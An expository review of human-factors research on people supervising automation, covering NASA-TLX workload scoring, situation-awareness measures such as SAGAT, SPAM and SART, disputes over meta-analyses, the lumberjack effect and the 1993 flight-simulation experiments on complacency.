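Hart and Staveland introduced weights to reduce differences between raters and make the score more sensitive to changes in the task. According to Babaei and colleagues, Thomas Nygren showed in 1991 that averaging several ratings, not weighting them, reduced the differences. Hart looked at 29 comparisons of the weighted and raw scores and found that the raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest. "It seems you can take your pick", she wrote. Most researchers now use the raw score, which is quicker. *Just Like This* (2026), a study of people working with graphics software, cites the raw score's greater use in recent work as one reason for choosing it.

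Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, defend the weights as information about what made a task demanding for each person. Volunteers read a chart, filled in one version of the questionnaire, and then used the full NASA-TLX to rate the experience of filling it in. Among those who did all 15 comparisons one by one, the average rating was 65.3 with weights and 51.8 without. Only seven people were in this group, and the gap does not show which average was more accurate. The comparisons also frustrated people, with median frustration at 70 for the full version and 40 for the short one, and the median time rose from 81 seconds to 156.

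The paired comparisons also limit the weight of any one scale to a third of the total, because each scale appears in only five of the 15 pairs. The fighter pilots in Mansikka and Virtanen's study instead assigned their weights by the Swing method, which Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues had considered when they re-examined the weighting in *Weight watchers* (2021). One pilot gave mental demand 49%. Even so, the weights made little difference to which missions ranked as more demanding.

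Published descriptions also differ on what the weights mean. NASA's manual tells researchers to collect them after people have had some experience of the task, by asking what contributed to its workload. Hart's 2006 review describes people setting them at the start of a study, according to their personal definition of workload. The 1988 chapter had rejected weights of that kind as not sensitive enough.

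### No threshold, and one score for the whole task

Nobody has established a score at which workload becomes too high. Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were "a long way from defining a useful 'redline'" that would apply across tasks, because people rate a task relative to others they have done, and some never use the ends of the scale. A designer can therefore say that one control room scored lower than another, but not that either score is safe. Published averages help only a little. The plant operator's 64 is well above Hertzum's average of 42, but an experienced operator might cope with that workload for hours while a novice might be close to failing. Nobody has established a lower limit either, so the score is a poor warning of underload.

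Most studies collect ratings after the task. Hart and Staveland recognised that people can then report only what they remember, because each moment's experience replaces the one before. It is also unclear how people combine an hour's experience into one rating. Bin Xie and Gavriel Salvendy distinguished between peak, average and total workload over the task, and argued that ratings reflect all three in unknown proportions. This matters for the uneven workload that Bainbridge described, because reducing the peak and reducing the average require different design changes.

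NASA's manual reports that when people in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation watched a replay of their work and rated it afterwards, their ratings correlated highly with those given at the time. But a replay restores much of what people would otherwise forget, so the result is weaker evidence about ratings made from memory alone. Researchers can also ask for ratings during the task, but this interrupts it. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) proposes using simulated agents to forecast people's scores before anyone attempts the task. This could help designers discard bad ideas early, but even a perfect forecast would have the same limitations as the ratings it predicted.

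### Use far from the cockpit

By 2006, researchers had extended the questionnaire's use from aircraft and air traffic control to cars, operating rooms, power plants and mobile phones. More recent studies that use it include *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), which tested robots that help people with dementia take their medication. De Winter suggested that the NASA-TLX may be popular partly because it had an early lead and carries NASA's name, and not because it is the best measure. The papers that Babaei and colleagues reviewed used 22 terms for what the questionnaire measured, including task difficulty and cognitive load, a concept from research on learning.

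Many researchers also change the questionnaire. *Assist-As-Needed* used ratings from 1 to 10, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of people working in teams with machines, used seven-point scales. Hart accepted that adapting the questionnaire to a new setting can be a good idea, but said that researchers must then validate the new version, and that calling it NASA-TLX makes results hard to compare. Mansikka and Virtanen followed part of this advice when they proposed dropping the physical demand scale for simulated fighter missions. The average of the other five scales had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the average of all six, partly because both averages include the same five scales. Mansikka and Virtanen called for a comparison with independent measures, such as heart and brain recordings.

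Small changes in layout can affect ratings. In an early comparison by Hart and Staveland, ratings were seven points higher on a computer than on paper, although the tasks ranked in nearly the same order. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that the lack of a standard for how the scales look and how answers are rounded may bias results. Taylor (2026), in *Tipping the Scales*, found that both response format and rounding significantly affected the distribution of ratings. Taylor also confirmed an old suspicion that the reversed performance scale confuses people. Someone who did very well and marks 90 instead of 10 adds 13 points to their raw score.

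HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an expert checklist, states that the original publication included a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no test of how the six scales group together. However, the 1988 chapter does include one measure of reliability. When people repeated the same tasks four weeks later, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83.

Babaei and colleagues ran a new test of the questionnaire's validity with 98 people, who typed sentences on an on-screen keyboard that highlights groups of letters in turn. The typist presses the space bar when the right group lights up. One set of people used a slower keyboard, on which the highlight moved every second, and the other used a faster one, on which it moved every half second. Typists needed an average of 11.8 moves per character on the faster keyboard and 5.6 on the slower one, which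 the researchers took as proof that the faster keyboard was harder to use. But the average raw NASA-TLX score was 48 for the faster keyboard and 52 for the slower one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They concluded that the questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect the difference in difficulty.

The two keyboards may not have felt very different, though, because both groups typed at about the same speed. At one second per move, 5.6 moves take 5.6 seconds, and at half a second per move, 11.8 moves take 5.9 seconds. Each person also rated only one keyboard and could not compare the two. Hart and Staveland had found that people disagree widely about the absolute workload of a task but agree fairly well on which of several tasks is harder. Having everyone use both keyboards would have been a fairer test.

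The same people also filled in the MRQ, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the NASA-TLX scores. This result is harder to explain away, because two questionnaires that both measured mental workload as a whole should agree much better. The NASA-TLX did pass a different test. People typed after either an easy or a hard memory exercise, and their average scores for the typing were nearly identical, at 49.9 and 50.6, so they could at least rate the workload of one task separately from that of the task before it.

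## The 1995 navigation experiment: measuring situation awareness

A workload score doesn't measure whether a supervisor knows what is going on. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an automated adviser, made the adviser fail, and checked whether people who had understood less of the situation took longer to recover. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons with robot arms, air traffic and a nuclear plant, and they disagree about how far the results apply outside the laboratory.

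### Three levels of awareness

Endsley's three levels of situation awareness are perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a driver on her way to a ferry perceives brake lights ahead and the time on the clock (level 1). She comprehends that the queue is on her route and that she has few minutes to spare (level 2). She projects that she will miss the ferry unless she takes the next exit (level 3).

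A driver has to see the queue to work out what it means, but she may see it and still not understand it. In a set of slides on automation, Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. Both settings begin with the same two digits, so a pilot could read the number correctly and still misunderstand what the aircraft was about to do.

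The distinction matters for design because a brighter display may help supervisors who overlook a warning, but it probably won't help much if they see the warning and don't understand what it implies.

### What Endsley and Kiris did

Endsley and Kiris considered several reasons why people struggle when automation fails. People may stop monitoring it closely. The automation may change or remove the feedback they used to rely on. Or they may keep watching but take the information in passively, because they no longer need it to decide anything.

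The participants were students, and the car navigation task was the only one they had to do. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, took over more or less of the work:

- **Manual control:** the person decided without help.
- **Decision support:** the system recommended a choice and the person decided.
- **Consensual control:** the system chose, and acted if the person agreed.
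- **Monitored control:** the system chose and acted unless the person vetoed it.
- **Full automation:** the system chose and acted alone.

These come close to levels 1, 4, 5, 6 and 10 on the scale in the 2000 framework. After people had worked with the expert system for a while, it failed and they had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris timed those decisions. They also asked factual questions about the situation, some to test perception and others to test comprehension.

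People understood the situation less well when the expert system was involved, and worst under full automation. They were also slower to decide after the system failed. They could still report the basic facts, so their perception had not suffered, but they had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant for the task. Their workload ratings did not differ reliably between levels of automation.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. If people had stopped looking, they should have done badly on the perception questions too. In a related finding from memory research, called the generation effect, people remember a word better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. Choosing a route oneself may help in the same way.

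The result does not show that people keep monitoring well in a busy control room, because the students had no other task to distract them. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs mainly when people have several tasks at once. The same supervisor could both process information passively and neglect monitoring.

The experiment also does not establish that poor comprehension caused the slow recovery. Comprehension and recovery both got worse as automation increased, but full automation could have slowed people down in another way, such as by leaving them out of practice at choosing. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary people's understanding of the situation while keeping the automation the same.

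In a follow-up study, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task at a wider range of automation levels, with several automation failures. Their performance in normal operation improved most when the machine carried out the actions, but this also made it harder for them to recover from a failure. Their situation awareness was higher when the machine selected the option. Automating a decision therefore does not always reduce people's awareness, and it may free them to look at the rest of the situation.

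### SAGAT: freezing the simulation

Endsley's main method for measuring awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. It works as follows:

1. Researchers analyse the task, usually with experienced operators, to find out what decisions it involves and what a person needs to know to make them. They turn these needs into questions at all three levels.
2. A person does the task in a simulator. At a random moment, the experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks the screens.
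3. The person answers a selection of the questions from memory.
4. The simulation resumes from where it stopped. The experimenter usually freezes it several times in a session.
5. Researchers compare each answer with what the simulator recorded at the moment of the freeze, and mark it right or wrong within a tolerance set in advance.

An air traffic controller might have to give the altitude of a particular flight (perception), say which aircraft are not following their instructions (comprehension), and name the pairs of aircraft that will come too close in the next few minutes if nobody intervenes (projection). If the flight is at 31,000 feet and the tolerance is 500 feet, an answer of 31,300 is correct. If controllers get 90% of the altitude questions right but only 55% of the questions about future conflicts, the display probably shows altitude well enough, and the designer should look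 for ways to help controllers anticipate conflicts.

The freeze comes at a random time so that nobody can prepare for it, and the blank screens stop people from looking up the answers. If someone had frozen the Royal Majesty's voyage at six in the evening and asked the watch officer where the displayed position was coming from, he would presumably have given the wrong answer, GPS.

Critics have asked whether SAGAT tests memory instead of awareness, and whether its interruptions disrupt the task. Endsley tested both concerns in simulator experiments with fighter pilots, published in 1995. The pilots' answers did not get noticeably worse for five or six minutes after a freeze, and freezing the simulation did not measurably affect how well they fought. These results are reassuring about using SAGAT with pilots, who handle the information constantly and know it well, but less so about using it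 with novices, or with supervisors who have barely touched the controls all day.

The questions may also affect the answers. Someone who has been asked about altitude three times will probably start paying attention to it. Asking different questions at each freeze reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### SPAM: asking while the work goes on

A controller who does not remember an altitude but knows where to find it gets no credit under SAGAT. Francis Durso and colleagues thought this missed part of situation awareness, because people in a well-designed control room leave much of the information on the screen until they need it. Their Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) therefore keeps the displays visible and the task running.

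The controller gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. The experimenter then asks the question and times the answer. The delay before accepting indicates workload, and the time to answer indicates awareness. When asked for an aircraft's altitude, a controller who remembers it answers at once, one who knows where to find it needs a moment to look, and one who has lost track has to search.

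Because SPAM does not require pausing the task, researchers can in principle use it during real work. But a question about a neglected aircraft draws the controller's attention to it, which may change the awareness that the researcher wants to measure. A controller may also put off questions until traffic is light, so that the answers come mostly from quiet moments, when awareness matters least. A fast answer can mean that the controller understands the traffic, or only that he reads the screen quickly.

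### SART: asking people to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, needs neither a simulator nor a list of correct answers. R. M. Taylor, a British aviation psychologist, developed it from aircrews' own descriptions of what awareness involved and published it in 1990. People rate ten aspects of their experience from 1 to 7, usually after the task. The ratings fall into three groups:

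- **Demand on attention:** how unstable, variable and complex the situation was (three ratings).
- **Supply of attention:** how alert the person was, how much they concentrated, how they divided their attention and how much mental capacity they had to spare (four ratings).
- **Understanding:** how much information they had, how good it was and how familiar the situation was (three ratings).

The researcher adds up each group and combines the totals:

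$$SA = U - (D - S)$$

where $U$ is understanding, $D$ is demand and $S$ is supply. Someone with 14 for understanding, 15 for demand and 18 for supply scores 14 − (15 − 18) = 17. The lowest possible score is −14 and the highest is 46.

The formula subtracts any shortage of attention from understanding and adds any surplus. This suits a pilot in combat, who may understand the situation but be about to lose track of it, better than it suits a supervisor of automation. Suppose the person in the example stops monitoring, so the situation feels simple and demand falls from 15 to 7. If the other ratings stay the same, the score rises from 17 to 25, although the person now knows less about what the machine is doing. SART also overlaps so much with workload questionnaires that a correlation between them may come partly from the similar questions, a problem that arises again in a later study of Army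 aviators.

### Whether self-ratings match what people know

People can't report gaps in their knowledge that they don't know about. The Royal Majesty's officers would probably have rated their awareness highly until minutes before the grounding, because every display they consulted agreed. In 1998 Endsley and three colleagues used both SAGAT and SART in a test of fighter displays and found no correlation between the scores. SART scores did correlate with the pilots' confidence in their own awareness.

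Endsley returned to the question in a 2020 meta-analysis, *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness*, which combined results from many studies. Its main conclusion was that what people believe they know is often a poor guide to what they do know.

Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside objective scores, because confidence affects what people do next. A navigator who is wrong about the ship's position may check a second receiver if unsure, but has no reason to if certain. Neither questionnaire ratings nor test answers alone would distinguish these two cases.

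### Whether awareness predicts performance

Endsley's theory is that good situation awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. People who know more should therefore do better when results are averaged over many people and tasks.

Endsley's second meta-analysis, which compared SAGAT with SPAM, appeared to support this strongly. (Both reviews are on the publication list of SA Technologies, the company Endsley founded.) The average correlation with performance was 0.46 for SAGAT, 0.41 for SPAM and 0.53 for questions asked once at the end of a trial. Endsley also judged SAGAT better than SPAM at detecting differences between designs, and less disruptive.

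Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to how Endsley selected results. Their paper, *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, explains that Endsley averaged only correlations that were positive and statistically significant, or nearly so. A paper that reported ten correlations, one of them significant, contributed only that one. It also received the same top mark for "predictiveness" as a paper in which all ten were significant.

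This selection matters a lot when samples are small. The median sample in these papers was 24 people. At that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant on the one-sided test that Endsley used, and about 0.27 to count as nearly significant. Weaker correlations were left out, so the average for a study of that size could not have been below about 0.27, whatever the true relationship was.

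The predictiveness mark has a similar problem. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.29. By Bakdash and colleagues' calculation, a study of 24 people then has a 41% chance of finding it significant. The typical paper reported three correlations, and if these are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is

$$1 - (1 - 0.41)^3 \approx 0.79$$

So about four in five papers would receive full marks even though most individual tests would fail. The proportion would rise with more tests per paper.

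When Bakdash and colleagues put back the results that Endsley had left out, they had 241 correlations from 38 papers, and only 117 of them had passed the filter. The average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so that share fell from about 21% to 8%. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned another 139 tests without giving usable figures, generally because the results were not significant. Ten papers also treated repeated measurements of the same person as if they came from different people. One of these had ten participants but reported a correlation as if it had 54.

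Endsley had explained leaving results out by saying that "not all SA is relevant to all performance measures." This is true, since a pilot's knowledge of the fuel level, for example, shouldn't predict how smoothly she lands. But a researcher has to decide which measures of SA and performance are relevant to each other before seeing which ones correlate. If only the pairs with significant correlations are counted as relevant, no result can count against the theory. Dekker and Hollnagel had made this criticism of such concepts in general.

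In a fuller search of the literature, Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average was 0.26, similar to the corrected figures. The likely range for any single correlation was from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness scores may perform no better, or slightly worse. They concluded that an intervention that improves awareness may not improve performance much, and that the major theories may need revising. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and described the association between awareness and task performance as moderate.

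The correlation may be weak because the tests are imprecise. A person who answers only a few questions gets a partly random score, and random error weakens any correlation. If half the variation in both the awareness scores and the performance scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.52 would appear as 0.26. Awareness could therefore still matter, but that would not help a designer who has to choose between two displays using the noisy scores. A designer who cares about how people perform after a failure should measure that performance as well, and use the awareness test to look for reasons for it.

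### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

Endsley and Kiris found that people had lower situation awareness when more of the task was automated. To see whether this held generally, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey conducted a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one design as more automated than another if it automated a later stage of the task, a stage at a higher level, or more stages.

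The researchers expected more automation to help while it worked but hurt more when it failed. They called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the designs within each experiment. A design that did significantly better ranked higher, and designs without a significant difference tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation for rankings, which is +1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

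| Outcome as automation increased | Studies | Rose | No clear change | Fell | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine performance. Workload tended to fall, but two experiments found the opposite. The average effect on awareness was barely significant, on a test that looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. In a later talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) called it "weak (although significant)" and added that the correlation did not prove that lost awareness caused the poor response to failures.

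The awareness figure has another problem. Onnasch and colleagues combined direct tests such as SAGAT with indirect signs, including cases in which people followed wrong advice or failed to act because the automation gave no alert. They counted these errors as evidence of poor awareness, but the errors are also poor responses to a failure, so part of the apparent link between awareness and failure response could come from counting the same errors twice.

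The drawbacks of automation seemed to grow sharply at the point on the scale where the machine goes from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments compared designs on either side of this boundary. The average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six had measured this, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin.

Endsley and Kiris had suggested that an intermediate level of automation might keep people aware while still reducing their workload. Onnasch and colleagues found no level that offered the benefits without drawbacks. They advised that people who must be able to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

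### A robot arm, and a display that helped controllers

One of the 18 experiments, which Li and Wickens ran with two colleagues, shows the trade-off. People steered a simulated robot arm, like the one astronauts use, and judged its position from three camera views. Some worked manually, some had an orange line on the screen showing the correct path, and the rest had an autopilot that followed the line for them. The first six runs went perfectly. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led the arm towards a table, and the alarm that should have warned them also failed.

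People with the autopilot were fastest and most accurate while the automation worked, but did worst when it failed. The orange line improved performance somewhat while it worked and hurt it very little when it failed, presumably because people who still had to steer kept looking at where the arm was going.

Wickens emphasises that the first failure is the worst, because people do not expect it at all. Each participant in such an experiment can have only one first failure, so hours of practice and testing produce one useful observation per person.

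He also describes an experiment by Fitri Trapsilawati that comes closer to the test that Endsley and Kiris's study lacked. Forty-eight people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a period of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants also had a display that showed the traffic from the side, so they could see climbs and descents. This group scored higher on SAGAT questions and handled the first failure much better than the other half.

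Both groups had the same automation, so the degree of automation did not cause the difference in recovery. But the side view also showed the second aircraft directly, so the controllers may have avoided the conflict either because they understood the traffic better in general or because the display showed them that particular problem. The display is a good design choice in either case.

### The objection from a nuclear control room

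Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same effects among expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief equipment, either without help from a computerised system or with one of three increasing degrees of help. During the tests, a valve failed to close.

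With more automation, the crews were not reliably worse at handling the fault, and their awareness scores rose. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems". They had already argued, in an earlier exchange with Kaber, that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should develop design principles by observing complex systems instead of deducing predictions from laboratory results.

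Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where DOA stands for degree of automation. Their most important point was that the nuclear study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, but in the study a valve failed while the system helping the crew kept working. It is unsurprising if people deal with a broken valve at least as well when they have more working help.

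They also objected to the awareness test, in which operators judged how important various plant measurements were at the time. An operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open. In SAGAT, the operator would have to report the valve's actual state. Jamieson and Skraaning's test may therefore have measured expertise as much as awareness, although knowing what to pay attention to is surely part of understanding a situation.

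The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks. It had only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, so it might also have missed a real difference. The operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the lumberjack pattern, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too readily. Some caution was reasonable because self-ratings match objective awareness poorly, but the ratings do at least count against the claim that the study offered no support for the model.

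The reply shows that the nuclear study did not refute the lumberjack effect, but not that the effect occurs among experts, which Wickens and colleagues accepted is still an open question. Several of their criticisms also apply to the evidence they rely on. The 2014 analysis used small experiments too, and treated every non-significant difference as a tie. The nuclear result is also useful in itself, because a plant's operators will deal with many equipment faults while their automation is working properly.

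Averages may not reveal rare lapses among experts. In a talk published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2018), Skraaning and Jamieson described searching data from a 2009 experiment, in which automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power and operators stepped in when equipment failed. The operators were unfamiliar with automation that controlled the whole plant, so the researchers expected some of them to lose track of what was happening. They combined awareness scores, task performance, video, simulator logs, interviews and a set of buttons that indicated whether an operator was in the loop, and narrowed the possible cases in stages to those they considered genuine. Such a search can find a crew that lost track for ten minutes in an otherwise good session. To learn whether automation made these lapses more common, researchers would need to search just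 as carefully among crews who ran the plant by hand.

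## The 1993 flight simulation: measuring complacency by missed failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured complacency by counting the automation failures that people missed in a simulated cockpit. People flew by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed most of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, but caught most of them when it varied. Many later experiments on complacency copy or adapt this one.

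### Three tasks on one screen

The simulation was the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, or MATB, a NASA program in which a person handles several flight-like tasks at once. The experiment used three of them:

- **Tracking:** the person uses a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window.
- **Fuel management:** the person switches pumps on and off to keep two main tanks at a set level.
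- **Engine monitoring:** the person watches four temperature and pressure gauges, and presses a key when a pointer moves away from its normal range.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the first of the two experiments in detail. Twenty-four adults who were not pilots practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. An automated system then took over the engine gauges, while they continued tracking and managing fuel by hand.

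The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block, at unpredictable moments. Usually the automation turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. After ten seconds the gauge returned to normal by itself, so someone who had missed the failure would probably never find out.

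At the high level of reliability, the automation corrected 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) and left two for the participant. At the low level it corrected nine (56.25%) and left seven. (Some later accounts give the low level as 52%.) For half the participants, reliability stayed constant, at the high level for six and the low level for six. For the other half, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes, so both halves faced the same average number of failures.

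Each participant completed four 30-minute sessions. The researchers expected constant reliability to cause more complacency than varying reliability, based on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". Langer argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that routine then strengthens this view. Automation whose reliability keeps changing should make such a view harder to form.

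### What people missed

In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ reliably, but after about 20 minutes the group with constant reliability was doing much worse. Overall, it noticed about 33% of the automation's failures, compared with about 82% for the group with alternating reliability. Both groups reacted about equally fast to the failures they noticed.

For the last 20 minutes the researchers shut the automation off, so people had to find all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant group improved but still did not catch up.

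In the second experiment, 16 other people only had to watch the gauges. They noticed nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was. So people could see the failures, and missed them only when they had other work.

Within the constant group, people with the more reliable automation did not do significantly worse than people with the less reliable automation. This is surprising, because the less reliable automation failed seven times in ten minutes, which gave people plenty of reason to check it. But there were only six people at each level of reliability, and their results varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Some of the variation may come from personal attitudes to automation, which researchers have tried to measure by questionnaire.

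If the 33% detection rate applies at the high level of reliability, the automation corrects 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block and the person catches about 0.7 of the other two, for a combined 92%. With alternating reliability, the automation corrects an average of 11.5 and the person catches about 3.7 of the remaining 4.5, for a combined 95%. The less reliable automation gives a slightly better overall result because people watch it more carefully. Nobody would make a cockpit system erratic for this reason, but a designer who compared only the automation's reliability would rank the two systems in the wrong order.

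### Where the attention went

The usual explanation is that people have limited attention and the manual tasks take most of it. A target drifts away as soon as someone stops steering, whereas the automation handles most problems with the gauges. When the automation's reliability stays constant, people gradually shift their attention to the manual tasks. The near-perfect detection in the second experiment supports this explanation.

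The instructions may have encouraged the shift. During practice, the researchers asked people to give the three tasks equal attention. When the automation took over the gauges, the researchers told them to focus on tracking and fuel, but also to supervise the automation because it was not completely reliable. Both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gap between 33% and 82%. But they make it harder to conclude that people who missed failures were monitoring too little, because the researchers had told them to focus on the other two tasks.

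If the constant group had moved its attention to tracking and fuel, it should have scored better on those manual tasks than the alternating group. It did not, which counts against this explanation. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded in 1992 that the groups had not divided their effort differently between the tasks.

Another possibility is that extra attention doesn't improve those scores much. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, found a similar result in simulated air traffic control. Automation that detected and resolved conflicts lowered people's workload, but they did no better at the tasks it left to them, and they reported feeling more disengaged. People may not use the attention they withdraw from the automation. Detection rates alone don't show where that attention went, so later researchers recorded people's eye movements.

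Missed failures may also make the automation look better than it is. In one block at the low level of reliability, someone who notices a third of the failures sees nine successful corrections and about two failures, so the automation appears to be about 80% reliable when it is really 56% reliable. Someone who notices 82% of the failures sees almost six, and would put its reliability at about 61%. If people judge the automation by what they see, those who check least have the least reason to check more. Neither experiment tested this, but it might help explain why the constant group did not stay alert even when failures were frequent.

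### An earlier experiment that found almost no effect

Thackray and Touchstone looked for complacency in 1989 and found very little (*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*). Forty students spent two hours at a simulated radar console that showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths. They had to spot pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant constantly comparing numbers on the screen.

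Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out these pairs. The researchers programmed it to miss two, one in the first half hour and one near the end. The other students had no aid, so the researchers could compare how well each group found the same two pairs. The aided students detected 35 of a possible 40, and the unaided students detected 36.

The aid did slow people down at first. Aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the first pair that the aid missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for unaided students. For the second pair, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the unaided students became slower.

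These students had no separate manual task to draw their attention away from the radar. They also had to watch for aircraft whose altitude reading disappeared, but they could do this while scanning the same screen. Their results therefore agree with the second experiment of 1993, in which people whose only task was monitoring did it well.

Other differences may have helped too. Thackray and Touchstone told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of their job, and later suggested that this may have kept them motivated. The students also had 90 seconds to notice a pair before it disappeared, while people in the 1993 experiment had ten seconds to notice a gauge. With a 20-second limit at the radar console, many of the slow responses would have counted as misses, and the aid would probably have looked more harmful early in the session. Detection rates depend on the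 time allowed for a response, so rates from different simulations are not directly comparable.

Thackray and Touchstone warned that two hours was a short time and that their results might not apply to real systems that hardly ever fail. They did not claim to have shown that complacency was harmless, and they thought a definite answer might need long field studies in which researchers introduced rare failures into realistic work.

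### Does more reliable automation make people worse?

In 2004 Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the main 1993 experiment as closely as they could, with 24 new participants in four groups of six. People whose automation had constant high reliability again did badly. Those with constant low reliability did about as well as those with alternating reliability. In 1993 the constant low reliability group had done about as badly as the constant high reliability group.

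Bagheri and Jamieson could not explain this, but suspected a difference in procedure because some details of the original were not readily available. One possible explanation is the instructions. In 1993 people were supposed to focus on the manual tasks, but Bagheri and Jamieson described all three tasks as equally important. An automation failure every minute and a half might lead people to watch the gauges more closely if they give them equal priority, but not if they put them last.

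In their replication, Bagheri and Jamieson also tested a simpler explanation, that people miss failures of highly reliable automation because the failures are rare and rare signals are harder to detect. They compared only the blocks with two failures. People whose automation alternated in reliability still noticed more of these failures than people whose automation was always highly reliable. The number of failures in a block therefore cannot be the whole reason, and people's experience in other blocks also made a difference.

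Over-trust did not clearly explain the result either. People who trusted the automation more tended to notice fewer failures (a correlation of −0.39), but average trust did not differ reliably between the four groups. With so few people, the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference in trust, so it could not rule one out.

Other experiments also suggest that the level of reliability matters. May, Molloy and Parasuraman varied it in 1993 and found that people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable. The experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests the same. The original finding of no difference between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability therefore looks like the exception, probably in part because the groups were small.

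### Pilots, practice and a spell of manual work

The people in the original experiment had only ten minutes of practice, so their results might not apply to professionals. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, by Singh, Singh and colleagues, reviews several experiments on this question, including some by Indramani Singh, who co-wrote the 1993 paper. In one experiment, pilots did the same simulation and had similar trouble noticing failures. Their flying experience therefore did not protect them, although MATB is much simpler than a cockpit and pilots may not bring their working habits to it.

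Professionals can also keep relying on automation after it starts to fail. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could choose whether to let a computer do a simple sorting task while they corrected the position of a moving marker. About 35% of students used the computer in normal conditions and 50% under high workload, and the share did not drop after the computer failed. In a later experiment, a third of the pilots left it on the whole time it was failing. Riley tested whether people chose to use automation rather than how well they monitored it, but his results are further evidence against assuming that experts will correct themselves.

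In experiments that Singh and colleagues review, people who practised the tasks by hand for 60 minutes were not significantly better at noticing automation failures than people who practised for 30 minutes. Longer practice with the automation running made no difference either, nor did feedback on performance. An hour is very little compared with a pilot's training, so these results apply only to short practice.

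A period of manual work in the middle of the job did help. In a 1993 experiment by Mustapha Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy, automation with a constant reliability of 87.5% monitored the gauges. After 40 minutes, one group took over the monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, people took over only if they had noticed fewer than 55% of the failures so far. When the automation resumed, people noticed more of its failures than before. The manual work may have helped by interrupting the routine, which would fit Langer's account. This is a more practical remedy for designers than unreliable automation, although someone has to be free to do the manual work.

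### One failure instead of dozens

The automation in the 1993 experiment failed 12 or 42 times an hour, depending on the reliability level, and no airline would accept an engine monitor that failed so often. The Royal Majesty's GPS, in contrast, had worked well for years. People who see a failure every few minutes know to expect another, so people may check a system they have never seen fail even less than the experiment suggests.

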